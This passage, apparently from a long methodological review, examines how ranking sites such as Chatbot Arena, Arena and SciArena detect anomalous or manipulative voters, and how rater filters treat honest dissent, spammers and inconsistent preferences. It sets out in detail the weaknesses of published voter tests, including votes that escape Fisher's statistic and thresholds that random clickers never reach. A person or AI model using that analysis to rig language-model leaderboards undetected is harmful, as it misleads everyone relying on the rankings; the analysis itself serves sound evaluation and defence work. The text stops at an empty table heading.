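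*Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest later method for raters. It fits a Bradley–Terry model, designed for yes/no votes, in which each judge has a slope on the consensus and a personal mixture of a few shared patterns of disagreement. The model allows negative slopes and gives confidence intervals for each judge's scores. An organiser could turn those intervals into p-values and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, although Yu and colleagues do not prove that this would meet a false discovery target. The intervals are also approximations that improve as each judge casts more votes, so they would be least reliable for the raters with 20 or 30 votes who make up much of an ordinary crowd.

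The model also measures each rater's disagreement with a consensus that biased raters can shift. Yu and colleagues added one source that always favoured certain items and cast about as many votes as all the original judges combined. On Chatbot Arena, a public collection of votes on language models, the correlation between the new consensus and the original one fell to 0.17. On another dataset it fell to −0.33, so a judge who followed the original ranking would have appeared to deviate.

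## Testing voters on public leaderboards as votes arrive

An organiser who pays raters can choose and train them, mix in pairs with known answers and stop giving work to careless raters. The organiser of a public leaderboard has much less control. On Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023 and is now called Arena, anyone can type a question, read answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The paper *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three votes each.

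Voters write their own prompts, so the site cannot easily show the same pair of answers twice or plant a pair whose better answer is already known. The site gives voters free use of the models but does not pay them, which removes one common reason to click through as fast as possible.

Some voters may be motivated by what they can gain from the result. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that companies use these rankings to market their models, and that removing 0.003% of the votes was enough to change which model came first.

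Open voting can still produce useful data. Graduate students who checked a sample of answers against outside sources agreed with the crowd's votes 73% to 83% of the time. Two of these students agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time.

### A p-value for every vote

Voting on a public leaderboard never ends, so the site has to judge voters while their votes are still coming in. Chiang and colleagues proposed a test for this, which they call a first step. It compares each new vote with what earlier voters said about the same two models:

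1. Code a vote as 1 if it favours the second model in the pair and 0 if it favours the first. For each new vote, calculate p = (1 + number of past votes at least as large as the new one) / (1 + number of past votes).
2. After the voter's j-th vote, combine the p-values with Fisher's method: M = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pⱼ). Unusual votes have small p-values and add a lot to M.
3. Choose five values of j at random between 1 and 100. At each one, flag the voter if M reaches the value that a chi-squared variable with 2j degrees of freedom exceeds with probability α/5.

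The number α is the highest acceptable chance of flagging a normal voter at any of the five checks. Dividing it by five allows for the five chances of a false alarm. The checks come at random points so that voters cannot plan around them.

Suppose α is 0.1, so each check uses a 2% level, and every pair has 99 past votes. A voter casts six votes:

| Vote | Past votes for the second model | New vote | p | M so far | Threshold |
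|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | Second | 0.10 | 4.6 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 19 | Second | 0.20 | 7.8 | 11.7 |
| 3 | 4 | Second | 0.05 | 13.8 | 15.0 |
| 4 | 30 | First | 1.00 | 13.8 | 18.2 |
| 5 | 9 | Second | 0.10 | 18.4 | 21.2 |
| 6 | 4 | Second | 0.05 | 24.4 | 24.1 |

No single vote here is strong evidence against the voter, but the total passes the threshold after the sixth. The test flags the voter only if the sixth vote is one of the five checkpoints, which has a 5% chance. Most voters leave before any check. A voter who casts three votes has about a 14% chance of being checked.

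The test also needs enough past votes on each pair of models. If a pair has only five, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, so even a very unusual vote is weak evidence against the voter. This is a particular problem for new models, whose scores are still easy to move.

Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that they use the procedure heuristically, partly because a voter's p-values are not fully independent. They also tried tests based on e-values, a measure of evidence that stays valid however often the site checks it, but those tests detected too little.

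### Which voters the formula can catch

The fourth vote in the example shows a weakness in the formula as printed. Every past vote is at least 0, so a vote for the first model, coded 0, always has a p-value of 1 and adds nothing to M, even if it goes against an overwhelming majority.

Fisher's method also suits continuous measurements better than votes. Its threshold rises with each vote on the assumption that a normal voter adds an average of 2 to the total per vote, but real votes add much less. On an evenly split pair, a vote for the second model adds 1.4 and a vote for the first adds nothing, for an average of 0.7.

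To see how much this matters, suppose past votes on every pair split 70:30, and the stronger model comes first in half of the pairs. After 50 votes, the average totals would be:

| Voter | Average M after 50 votes |
|---|---|
| Votes like the crowd | 31 |
| Clicks at random | 39 |
| Always votes against the majority | 60 |
| Threshold for a flag (α = 0.1) | 131 |

None of these voters comes close to the threshold, and more votes would not help, because the threshold grows faster than their totals. A random clicker's total would grow by 2 per vote only if the pairs split about 98:2. The test would work better if it treated both models alike, so that any minority vote got a small p-value, but it would still need just over 100 votes to catch a voter who always opposed a 70:30 majority.

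The test flagged some voters in a trial, so either those voters saw many lopsided pairs or the site's code handles votes differently from the published formula.

### The trial on 50 users

For the trial, Chiang and colleagues picked out 25 anomalous users by hand. These users had typed highly repetitive or meaningless prompts, such as "hi" a hundred times. The researchers also drew 25 normal users at random from those with at least 50 votes, after checking that their prompts looked ordinary. With α at 0.1, the results were:

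| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous users | 13 | 12 | 25 |
| Normal users | 1 | 24 | 25 |

The paper reports a "90% true positive" rate and a true negative rate of 60–70% for the method. These figures appear to be the share of flagged users who were anomalous (13 of 14, or 93%), which is called precision, and the share of unflagged users who were normal (24 of 36, or 67%). The usual true positive rate is the share of anomalous users that the test catches, which is 13 of 25, or 52%, and the usual true negative rate is the share of normal users that it leaves unflagged, which is 24 of 25, or 96%.

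The test rarely flagged normal users but missed almost half of the anomalous ones. The researchers examined the misses and found users who behaved oddly only some of the time.

The trial provides little evidence about manipulators. A person who types "hi" a hundred times may be bored or testing the site, and could still vote for the friendlier greeting each time. Someone trying to promote a model might type sensible questions. The normal users were also unusual, since the average user had cast fewer than three votes.

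### When anomalous voters are rare

Half of the users in the trial were anomalous, which made the flags look more reliable than they would be on a real website. If 1% of 10,000 users were anomalous and the test performed as it did in the trial, it would catch 52 of the 100 anomalous users and wrongly flag 396 (4%) of the 9,900 normal users. Only 52 of the 448 flags would be correct.

| Share of users who are anomalous | Correct flags per 10,000 users | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
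|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,600 | 200 | 93% |
| 10% | 520 | 360 | 59% |
| 1% | 52 | 396 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 400 | 1% |

The false discovery rate, the share of flagged users who are actually normal, is 88% in the third row, although the test has not changed. For nine in ten flags to be correct when 1% of users are anomalous, the test would have to flag no more than about 1 in 1,700 normal users.

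The 4% false alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from one false alarm among 25 users. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%. If 1% of users are anomalous, the share of flags that are correct would fall from 84% at the lowest rate to about 3% at the highest. A site could narrow this range with little effort by running the test on several thousand ordinary accounts and reading the prompts of a sample of those it flags.

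False flags also affect the ranking. If so few votes can decide first place, a filter that discards the votes of hundreds of normal users might change the leader, especially if those users have similar preferences.

### SciArena and today's Arena

Although the test had only a small trial, *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adopted it for a site where researchers ask questions about scientific literature and compare two answers with citations. The first voters were 102 researchers, each with an hour of training. The public can also vote, but their votes count only if they pass the test and agree to the terms of use. SciArena's description of the test differs from the original in picking the five checkpoints from the votes a user has actually cast, so people with few votes are still tested.

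SciArena has fewer past votes per pair to compare voters with. Its 47 models form 1,081 pairs, so its 20,832 votes average about 19 per pair. With 19 past votes, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05.

Three of the researchers reviewed a sample of public votes and were able to judge 133 of them. They considered 98 clearly reasonable, 23 debatable and 12 wrong. A 9% error rate is encouraging for an open website, but without a similar review of the votes the test rejected, we cannot tell whether the test contributed to that rate.

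Chatbot Arena's own practice is harder to establish. In May 2024, LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, said that its process for identifying anomalous users was public (LMSYS, 2024). But a later policy, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, listed statistical methods among the defences the site still planned to introduce.

Arena was filtering voters by 17 September 2025, when it announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* the removal of votes from users with "statistically anomalous voting patterns", whose votes it described as arbitrary. The entry does not give the test, the cut-off or the share of votes removed, so it is unclear whether the filter was the 2024 test. In January 2026 Arena began applying its data-quality filters more consistently, which it says barely changed the rankings.

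Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), does not describe a test of voters, and refers readers to its papers, open code and changelog. More detail would be welcome because Arena also sells evaluations to the developers whose models it ranks, according to its *FAQ*.

Arena has published more about its prompt filters. Since July 2025 it has limited the number of votes it keeps on each of the most common prompts, which removes around 10% of all votes. This filter would probably catch a user who types "hi" a hundred times, regardless of how that person voted. Another filter removes conversations in which users try to find out which model they are talking to, and affects less than 4% of votes.

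In May 2026 Arena also found that voters in one type of comparison favoured the model on the left. It added a side term shared by all voters to the Bradley–Terry fit. This term corrects the ranking but does not identify voters who keep clicking the same side.

### Simulating an ordinary voter

Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, propose a test that avoids the mismatch between votes and Fisher's method. The site first uses past votes to estimate how likely an ordinary voter is to cast each possible vote. It multiplies these probabilities over a voter's whole record to get the likelihood L, and then calculates

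T = −2 ln L

A large T means an ordinary voter would be unlikely to produce this record. The site simulates many ordinary voters, each with the same number of votes as the real voter, and calculates T for each. The p-value is the share of simulated voters whose T is at least as high as the real voter's. If 4 of 1,000 simulated voters score that high, the p-value is 0.004. Huang and colleagues flag any voter whose p-value is below 0.01.

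The comparison is fair because the simulated voters also cast yes-or-no votes. On pairs that split 70:30, a voter who always opposed the majority would be caught after four votes, since an ordinary voter would oppose it four times in a row only 0.8% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a random clicker would require about 55 votes.

If 1% of users are anomalous and the test has a 1% false alarm rate, about half of the users it flags will be ordinary voters, even if it catches every anomalous user. The actual false alarm rate is probably higher, because the simulation assumes all ordinary voters have the same tastes. Running the test again after each new vote would raise the rate further.

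A manipulator whose other votes look ordinary is hard to detect with this test or any other test of votes. Huang and colleagues therefore consider a site that keeps its accurate scores private and publishes scores with random noise added. The site can then check which set of scores better explains a voter's record:

Λ = (probability of the votes under the published scores) / (probability of the votes under the accurate scores)

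A large Λ suggests that the voter is following the leaderboard rather than judging the answers. If both sets of probabilities are right, no other test catches more such voters at the same false alarm rate. The researchers calculate each model's probability by multiplying its Bradley–Terry chances of beating each of the others. These products do not add up to 1 (three equal models would get a quarter each), so a site would have to rescale them.

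In their experiments, more noise improved detection but moved models further from their proper places on the public list. A rough calculation suggests that the price is steep. Take a rating scale on which a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one, and a voter who follows the published scores on pairs that are in fact evenly matched:

| Typical size of the noise, in points | Votes needed to detect the voter | Chance that two models 50 points apart swap places |
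|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 6,000 | 0.02% |
| 50 | about 250 | 24% |
| 100 | about 65 | 36% |

The number of votes needed is calculated for an 80% chance of detection at the 1% significance level. If the noise is small enough to keep the ranking usable, it is too small for the test to detect anyone who casts an ordinary number of votes.

Keeping the accurate scores secret would also conflict with publishing the votes. LMArena promised to release all the votes behind its public leaderboard from July 2025 so that outsiders could reproduce the results, and anyone who did so would recover the accurate scores.

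It is unclear how much manipulation occurs. Chatbot Arena's operators told Huang and colleagues that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. This is some reassurance, but operators with weak detection would know of few attempts even if many occurred.

### Login and rate limits

Requiring voters to log in is a defence that does not depend on how they vote. Huang and colleagues consider it the most effective way to make extra accounts harder to obtain. A site can ask voters to sign in with an email address, a social media profile or a phone number. Most honest voters already have one of these, but a person who wants hundreds of accounts has to obtain hundreds of credentials. However, people may ask different questions or stay away if they are no longer anonymous.

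Having voters log in would also improve the tests. Chatbot Arena's 2024 test identifies voters by IP address. Everyone in an office or university may share one address, so flagging it can punish several people for one person's votes. A person who votes at home and on a phone may have several addresses, so a manipulator's votes may be split into records that are each too short to test.

Rate limits cap the number of votes each account can cast in a given period. Huang and colleagues suggest basing the cap on the number of votes honest users normally cast, for example the median. Such a cap would be very strict on Chatbot Arena. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.8 million votes from 491,867 identifiers based on IP addresses, an average of fewer than four votes each. On the pairs of models they analysed in detail, the most active 1% of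 identifiers cast 22% of the votes, or about 70 each.

A tight cap would limit the damage any one of these heavy voters could do, but it would also discard many votes from the site's keenest users and leave nobody with a record long enough for a statistical test. A looser daily cap seems a better compromise, because it slows a burst of votes but still lets a long record build up over several weeks.

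When Huang and colleagues began working with Chatbot Arena's developers, the site already had rate limits and bot protection. It was also adding login and reCAPTCHA, Google's tool for distinguishing people from bots.

### When honest voters change their standards

A test against past votes assumes that a new honest voter behaves like the earlier ones. Chen and colleagues found that this was only partly true on Chatbot Arena. They looked at 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed during that time. Voters could choose a winner, declare a tie, or say that both answers were bad.

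For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that received many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Harder prompts do not seem to explain the change. With controls for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty, the monthly rise was still 1.63 points.

People seem to have become harder to please as better models appeared. Individual voters grew harsher over time, by 1.90 points a month among identifiers active for at least a month. Newcomers were also harsher from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived.

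Choices between the two answers were much steadier. Over 2024, the estimated change in the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner was zero, give or take about two points. The share had fallen in the first months after May 2023, when the site had few votes and few models, so those early votes make a poor comparison group.

The effect of drift therefore depends on what the test counts. A test that uses only which model won would have been fairly safe in 2024, but one that treats "both are bad" as a separate kind of vote would not have been. Suppose a site expects 15.5% of votes to be "both are bad" and flags anyone who casts 13 or more in 50. The rule flags about 4% of honest voters if their actual rate is 15.5%, but 38% if that rate rises to 23.3%.

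The simplest remedy is to compare voters only with recent votes on the same pair. This already happens to some extent because models are added and removed quickly. Half of the votes Chen and colleagues studied were on pairs that stayed in use for about two months or less. For longer-lived pairs, a short window leaves fewer votes for comparison. The site could instead estimate the monthly change from other pairs and subtract it. When Chen and colleagues tried this on models with many votes, the average rise fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

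Neither remedy helps when a voter asks about different topics from everyone else. Chiang and colleagues had a language model judge answers from GPT-4 and the weaker Llama-2-70b-chat on several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. If programmers cast most of the past votes on this pair, an honest voter who asks about films and often prefers Llama will look anomalous. The site could compare voters within each topic, but most pairs would then have too few past votes on each topic for a useful test.

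## Telling honest disagreement from carelessness and manipulation

User1 and User2 are the two unusual Human Age raters described earlier. User1 largely reverses the common ranking, and Xu and colleagues call this rater "clearly an adversarial voter". They call User2 a better consultant than the majority on one pair, the people aged 46 and 51. This is the only pair that the common ranking gets wrong, out of the 28 possible pairs of the eight photographs in their example.

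That pair cannot justify treating the two raters differently. A rater who completely reversed the common ranking would also put the 51-year-old first, and would get only that pair right out of the 28. Someone guessing would get it right half the time. It would be sounder to compare how many of the 28 pairs each rater got right, which is possible here because the ages are known but would not be possible for the college votes.

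A low score would be a good reason to distrust User1's votes, but it would not show that User1 was hostile. Putting faces in roughly the reverse order of age requires looking at them, so User1 was probably paying attention. The raters were volunteers with no obvious reason to sabotage a ranking of ages, and it seems at least as likely that User1 misread the question as that User1 acted maliciously.

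An organiser can often tell from the votes whether a rater paid attention, but not why they voted as they did.

### Testing attention with cycles

Ask a rater to compare A with B, B with C, and A with C. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sets of votes:

| A or B? | B or C? | A or C? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | Order A-B-C |
| A | C | A | Order A-C-B |
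| A | C | C | Order C-A-B |
| B | B | A | Order B-A-C |
| B | B | C | Order B-C-A |
| B | C | C | Order C-B-A |
| A | B | C | Cycle |
| B | C | A | Cycle |

A random clicker produces all eight equally often, so 2 in 8 of their triples, or 25%, form a cycle. An attentive rater produces a cycle only by making mistakes. Suppose the rater's own order is A-B-C and each vote goes against it with probability τ, independently of the others. A cycle appears if the rater gets only A against C wrong, or gets both of the other pairs wrong and A against C right:

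P(cycle) = τ(1 − τ)² + τ²(1 − τ) = τ(1 − τ)

With a mistake rate of 15%, about 13% of triples form a cycle. Real raters should produce fewer cycles, because they make fewer mistakes on items that are far apart. If the mistake rate is 20% for each of the two neighbouring pairs and 5% for the best and worst items, the average is still 15%, but only 7% of triples form a cycle.

This test never uses the common ranking, so it does not penalise a rater for disagreeing with it. The difference from a filter based on agreement is large. With a 15% mistake rate for everyone who looks at the items, and random placement of the sides, the expected results are:

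| Rater | Votes that match the common ranking | Triples that form a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive, same order as the crowd | 85% | 13% |
| Honest dissenter, unrelated order | 50% | 13% |
| Honest dissenter, opposite order | 15% | 13% |
| Manipulator, opposite order | 15% | 13% |
| Random clicker | 50% | 25% |
| One-sided clicker | 50% | 25% |

Removing the raters who agree least with the crowd would exclude a careful person who holds the opposite view before it excluded random clickers. Agreement also cannot separate a random clicker from a dissenter whose ranking is unrelated to the crowd's, but counting cycles in each rater's choices (A over B, B over C, C over A) can.

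The test needs raters who have judged all three pairs in many triples. A rater who judged 150 randomly chosen pairs of the 435 in Human Age would complete about 164 triples. A random clicker would produce about 41 cycles among them, give or take 6, and an attentive rater about 21, so the two would be easy to tell apart. In World College, a rater with the average 26 votes has about a 1 in 850 chance of completing even one triple. To use the test on such a large collection, an organiser has to plan for it, for example by giving each rater eight items and showing all 28 pairs. Each rater would then complete 56 triples, with an average of 14 cycles from a random clicker and 7 from an attentive rater.

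A rater with few cycles is following some rule, but it may not be the one the organiser asked for. Somebody who always picks the longer text or the more famous college will produce almost no cycles. A high count can come from carelessness, but also from a careful rater who finds the items equally good, or who weighs several criteria and lets different ones decide different pairs. Using triples of items that clearly differ in quality reduces the number of cycles caused by near-ties.

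### Why votes cannot reveal intent

In the table above, the honest dissenter with the opposite order and the manipulator have identical figures. More data would not separate them. By Bayes' rule,

odds of manipulation after the votes = odds before the votes × P(votes if manipulator) / P(votes if honest dissenter)

If both raters use the same order and make mistakes at the same rate, the two probabilities are equal, so the fraction is 1. An organiser who believed that 1 in 20 raters with this order was a manipulator should still believe it after 10 votes or 10,000, because extra votes make the rater's order clearer but not the motive. For example, a proud graduate and a paid promoter may both choose the same college every time it appears.

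Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a related result for anonymous votes. If two explanations predict exactly the same votes, any test to tell them apart will give the wrong answer at least half the time under at least one of them, even with a better model or a larger sample.

Votes help to tell honest disagreement from carelessness and manipulation when the organiser knows what sincere raters could plausibly believe. Hardly anyone sincerely thinks that a two-year-old looks older than a 46-year-old, so a rater who repeatedly votes that way has probably misread the question or is voting insincerely. Votes help least on questions of taste, such as which college is more attractive, because a rater could sincerely prefer any college.

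### Evidence from outside the votes

Other information can change the odds, although each kind also has an innocent explanation:

| Evidence | What would suggest manipulation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Many new accounts favour one item in the same week | A fan forum shared the link and its members voted sincerely |
| Timing | Votes arrive faster than anyone could read the items | The rater already knows the items |
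| Stake in the result | The rater works for the company behind one item | Employees may sincerely prefer their own product |
| Stated reasons | Several accounts give the same explanation | The raters asked the same chatbot for help with the wording |

Coordination is probably the most useful of these, because it concerns many accounts at once. If two raters voted independently on the same 20 evenly split pairs, they would give identical answers about once in a million times. Shared taste makes a match more likely, so the organiser should compare the accounts with other people who like the same item, and check when and where the accounts were opened.

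Response time is harder to interpret. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that how long a person takes to compare two items can indicate how strongly they prefer one. Discarding quick votes could therefore remove some of the firmest opinions along with the careless ones.

Raters' explanations can help identify mistakes. Weber-Genzel and colleagues (2024) collected explanations and had them evaluated to separate errors from valid disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another. Giving explanations is more work for every rater, and a manipulator can invent a good reason or ask a chatbot for one.

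A stake in the result is a practical criterion because the organiser can act on it without judging anyone's sincerity. For example, a rule that bars employees from voting on their own company's products applies to honest and dishonest employees alike. The rule works only if the organiser can identify the employees.

### What one vote per rater hides

Attention tests rely on linking several votes to the same person. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show what happens without that link. They describe each rater's taste by weights on item features, such as relevance and style, and use the Bradley–Terry model for the votes. If half the raters have one set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights, their preferences cancel out and every pair splits 50:50.

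For example, let the first camp give A, B and C scores of 1, 0 and −1, and let the second camp reverse them. The first camp chooses A over B 73% of the time and the second 27%, for an average of 50%. Random clickers would produce the same split. If each rater casts only one vote, it is impossible to distinguish two camps with opposing opinions from random clickers, however many raters there are.

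*From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), attributes this result to "Qin et al.", but its reference list gives the paper by Chidambaram and colleagues. The survey also omits the condition that each rater votes only once, which makes the result sound more general than it is.

Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the types of rater in a crowd. In the example, each rater would compare A with B and B with C. A member of either camp would favor the same end of the ranking in both votes 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a rater clicking at random. About 170 raters would usually be enough to detect the difference.

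Knowing that a crowd contains two camps is much easier than knowing who belongs to which. Chidambaram and colleagues show that many votes on sufficiently varied pairs can determine an individual rater's weights, but the number needed grows with the number of features. The raters in the four datasets cast at least 23 votes each on average, so the one-vote result does not rule out learning their tastes, although many raters cast too few for a precise estimate.

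Another solution is to ask each rater to choose the best of three items. With the same scores, the two camps together would choose A 38% of the time, B 24% and C 38%, whereas random clickers would choose each a third of the time. B's low share distinguishes the camps from random clickers. B is the middle item, and relatively few people in either camp like it best.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested this idea on simulated raters who each made a single choice. Each rater had one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. On the two opposites, language models trained on three-way choices predicted preferences with 58% accuracy, compared with 52% and 55% for models trained on pairs. The three-way models did slightly worse on the third personality. Models trained with the personalities known reached 76% and 77% on the two opposites, so asking for a third option closed only part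 of the accuracy gap.

### Repeats and a "can't tell" button

An even split can also arise because raters have no preference and the interface forces them to choose. Saravanan and colleagues show that a 50:50 split in anonymous votes has three possible explanations: everyone is unsure and chooses by chance, half the raters firmly prefer one item and half the other, or nobody has a preference. The organiser might collect more votes in the first case, report the split in the second and drop the pair in the third.

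Repeating the pair to the same raters separates firm disagreement from chance. The formula compares how often two different raters conflict with how often one rater conflicts with their own earlier vote:

persistent disagreement = 2 × (conflicts between raters − conflicts within raters)

On an evenly split pair, two raters disagree 50% of the time. If raters change their own answers 23% of the time when they see the pair again, persistent disagreement is 2 × (0.50 − 0.23) = 0.54. The value would be 0 if everyone chose at random and 1 if raters split into two equal groups and always repeated their answers.

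Repeating comparisons still doesn't show how many raters had no preference, so Saravanan and colleagues also need an option to abstain, such as a "can't tell" button. In their simulations, only repeats and abstentions together reliably separated the kinds of disagreement. With 64 repeats of one pair, the estimate of persistent disagreement would have a standard error of about 0.1, so an organiser with a small budget would do better to combine results from many pairs.

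Their proof assumes that a rater's two answers are independent given the rater's taste. People who remember their first answer and repeat it will look more certain than they are. Persistent disagreement may also come from different readings of the question, as the researchers acknowledge, and a determined manipulator would disagree just as persistently.

### Filters tested on known spammers

Most studies of spam filters cannot check whom the filters remove, because researchers rarely keep the answers of people they have excluded. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, considered 22 datasets and found only two that met their needs:

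| Dataset | Task | Raters | Known spammers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | Rate 350 items for harmful language on a 3-point scale | 123 | 19 |
| MTurk survey | Answer 16 questions about crowd work on a 7-point scale | 207 | 40 |

One study scored every rater with three common filters and removed those with the lowest scores. Cohen's kappa measures agreement with other raters beyond what chance would produce. CrowdTruth also measures agreement, but gives less weight to disagreement on ambiguous items. MACE estimates how often a rater gives the true answer instead of following a personal habit, such as always choosing "no".

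Keeping every rater in the MTurk survey classifies 81% of them correctly, because 167 of the 207 were honest. No filter was more accurate at any cut-off, so each removed at least as many honest raters as spammers. On DICES-350, kappa and MACE were more accurate than keeping everyone when they removed fewer than 10% of the raters, and they did best at about 2–4%. That is at most five people, so even if all five were spammers, the filter would have missed 14 of the 19 spammers.

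Fleisig and colleagues found that once a filter removed more than about 5% of raters, the average answers moved further from those of the honest raters. The filters also generally reduced the variety of answers, and CrowdTruth reduced it the most.

Most spammers had scores and answer patterns much like those of honest raters. The few who stood out, mainly in DICES-350, gave nearly the same answer every time, so their answers were less random than those of honest raters. When the researchers replaced the real spammers with simulated ones, all three filters (kappa, CrowdTruth and MACE) worked well against raters who answered at random. Against raters who always gave the most common answer, kappa and CrowdTruth failed on both datasets, while MACE was perfect on DICES-350 but failed on the MTurk survey. Kappa and CrowdTruth failed because they give higher scores to raters who agree more with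 others, and the most common answer produces a lot of agreement.

The spammer labels may contain mistakes. The original teams assigned them using attention checks, other records and the answers themselves. If those teams treated repetitive answers as a sign of spamming, that could partly explain the finding that recognisable spammers are repetitive.

These were rating tasks, and some of the results would change with pairwise votes. A rater who always answers "no" can agree with the majority on most items, but one who always clicks left agrees only half the time if the software randomises the sides. Raters who always give the same response are therefore easier to find in pairwise data, especially with a test for position bias. A shortcut such as always choosing the more famous college is closer to always answering "no", because it often matches the majority, and neither a position test nor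 a count of cycles would catch it.

The warning about agreement applies more directly, because in both kinds of task a filter that treats distance from the majority as poor quality will remove dissenters. The 5% figure comes from two datasets with 15% and 19% spammers, so it is a reason for caution and not a general cut-off. If a quarter of the raters in a crowd always clicked left, removing all of those raters would be reasonable.

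### Allowing groups to have different answers

One way to protect dissenters is to stop assuming that every item has a single true answer. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, extend MACE by giving each item one true answer per group of raters. A group might consist of people of the same age or gender. When a rater labels an item, the probability of answer a is

P(a) = c × [1 if a is the group's answer, otherwise 0] + (1 − c) × h(a)

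The rater's competence, c, is the probability that they give their group's answer, and h describes what they do the rest of the time. A rater who consistently gives their group's answer can therefore have high competence, even if most of the crowd disagrees.

Ivey and colleagues simulated 150 raters, split 80/20 into two groups, and 500 items with five labels each. They varied how often the groups disagreed and how often raters ignored the items. On average, NUTMEG's competence estimates correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. MACE became less accurate about the minority's answers as the groups disagreed more, while NUTMEG recovered most of them.

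The simulation favored NUTMEG because every attentive rater gave exactly their group's answer. In real groups, some attentive raters disagree with the rest of their group, and NUTMEG would treat their disagreement as low competence. NUTMEG reduces the problem of mistaking honest disagreement for carelessness but does not remove it.

Working out a small group's answers also takes many more labels. When the minority made up 30% of raters, five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy on the minority's answers. When it made up 10%, 15 labels per item were too few to reach that accuracy. If an organiser picks five raters at random for each item from a crowd with a 10% minority, 59% of items will have no label from the minority. Recruiting more people from the small group would help more than collecting extra labels from everybody.

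Ivey and colleagues also trained language models on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness, with raters grouped by gender, age, race or education. For politeness, models trained on labels processed by NUTMEG predicted each group's answers better than those trained with the alternatives. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly. The researchers take this to mean that opinions about offensiveness did not vary systematically between these groups in the data.

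The same idea could work for pairwise votes, with a separate set of item scores for each group. But the organiser needs to know which group each rater belongs to. Ivey and colleagues mention inferring the groups from raters' behaviour, but they did not test this, and it would be risky where manipulation is possible. A hundred accounts run by one person would vote alike, form their own group and receive high competence scores for agreeing with one another. Letting raters declare their own groups is little safer if anyone can open an account.

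### Answers that express no preference

Protecting disagreement makes sense only if the raters have opinions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many do not. They draw on research from the 1960s in which the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the answers were only weakly related, which suggested that many people had answered without a settled opinion. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

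Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish between non-attitudes, preferences that people construct on the spot, genuine preferences, and measurement faults such as a confusing task. They looked for these in two datasets of ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, where people rated chatbot answers, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Of 44 cases in which a person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, the researchers classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement faults and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. The cases were chosen for being inconsistent, so these proportions do not show how common non-attitudes are.

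In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. Three pairs of requests had the same meaning but different wording, and 16.7% of the paired ratings on them differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. PluriHarms reports that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks, so carelessness does not fully explain it.

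When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent PluriHarms raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of requests. The inconsistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the consistent half. The researchers conclude that inconsistency does not average out like random noise, and that counting all raters equally makes the verdicts more permissive.

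The limits of the scale may explain part of that gap. A rater who considers nearly every request extremely harmful will give scores close to 100, so those scores can't differ much. A rater who sees degrees of harm will use more of the scale and has more chances to look inconsistent. If this explanation is right, the filter partly selects for strict raters, and some of the 18.6% comes from removing honest raters who are more lenient. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve models trained on such ratings.

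Their concern is in tension with that of Fleisig and colleagues, who fear that filters discard real opinions. The two are easier to reconcile than they appear, because the filters measure different things. Kappa and CrowdTruth penalise raters who disagree with other people, while Ghafouri and colleagues remove raters whose own ratings are inconsistent. The second kind of filter keeps consistent dissenters, but it also keeps spammers who give every item the same score. In pairwise voting, repeating pairs with the sides swapped catches these spammers, because a rater who always picks the same side will give contradictory answers.

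The balance also depends on what raters do when they have no preference. If they click at random, their votes mostly leave the order unchanged, so keeping a few of them does less harm than removing dissenters who would have changed the ranking. Raters who instead pick the longer text or the more familiar name shift the ranking toward those items, and they may look perfectly consistent.

A rater may also have firm preferences on some pairs and none on others, so removing that rater discards good votes along with uninformative ones. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changed the distribution of answers. A "can't tell" button similarly lets raters decline to judge a single pair without casting doubt on their other votes.

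## Removing, correcting, weighting or reversing a flagged rater

After flagging a rater, the organiser still has to decide what to do with that rater's votes.

| Response | What happens to the votes | What it assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
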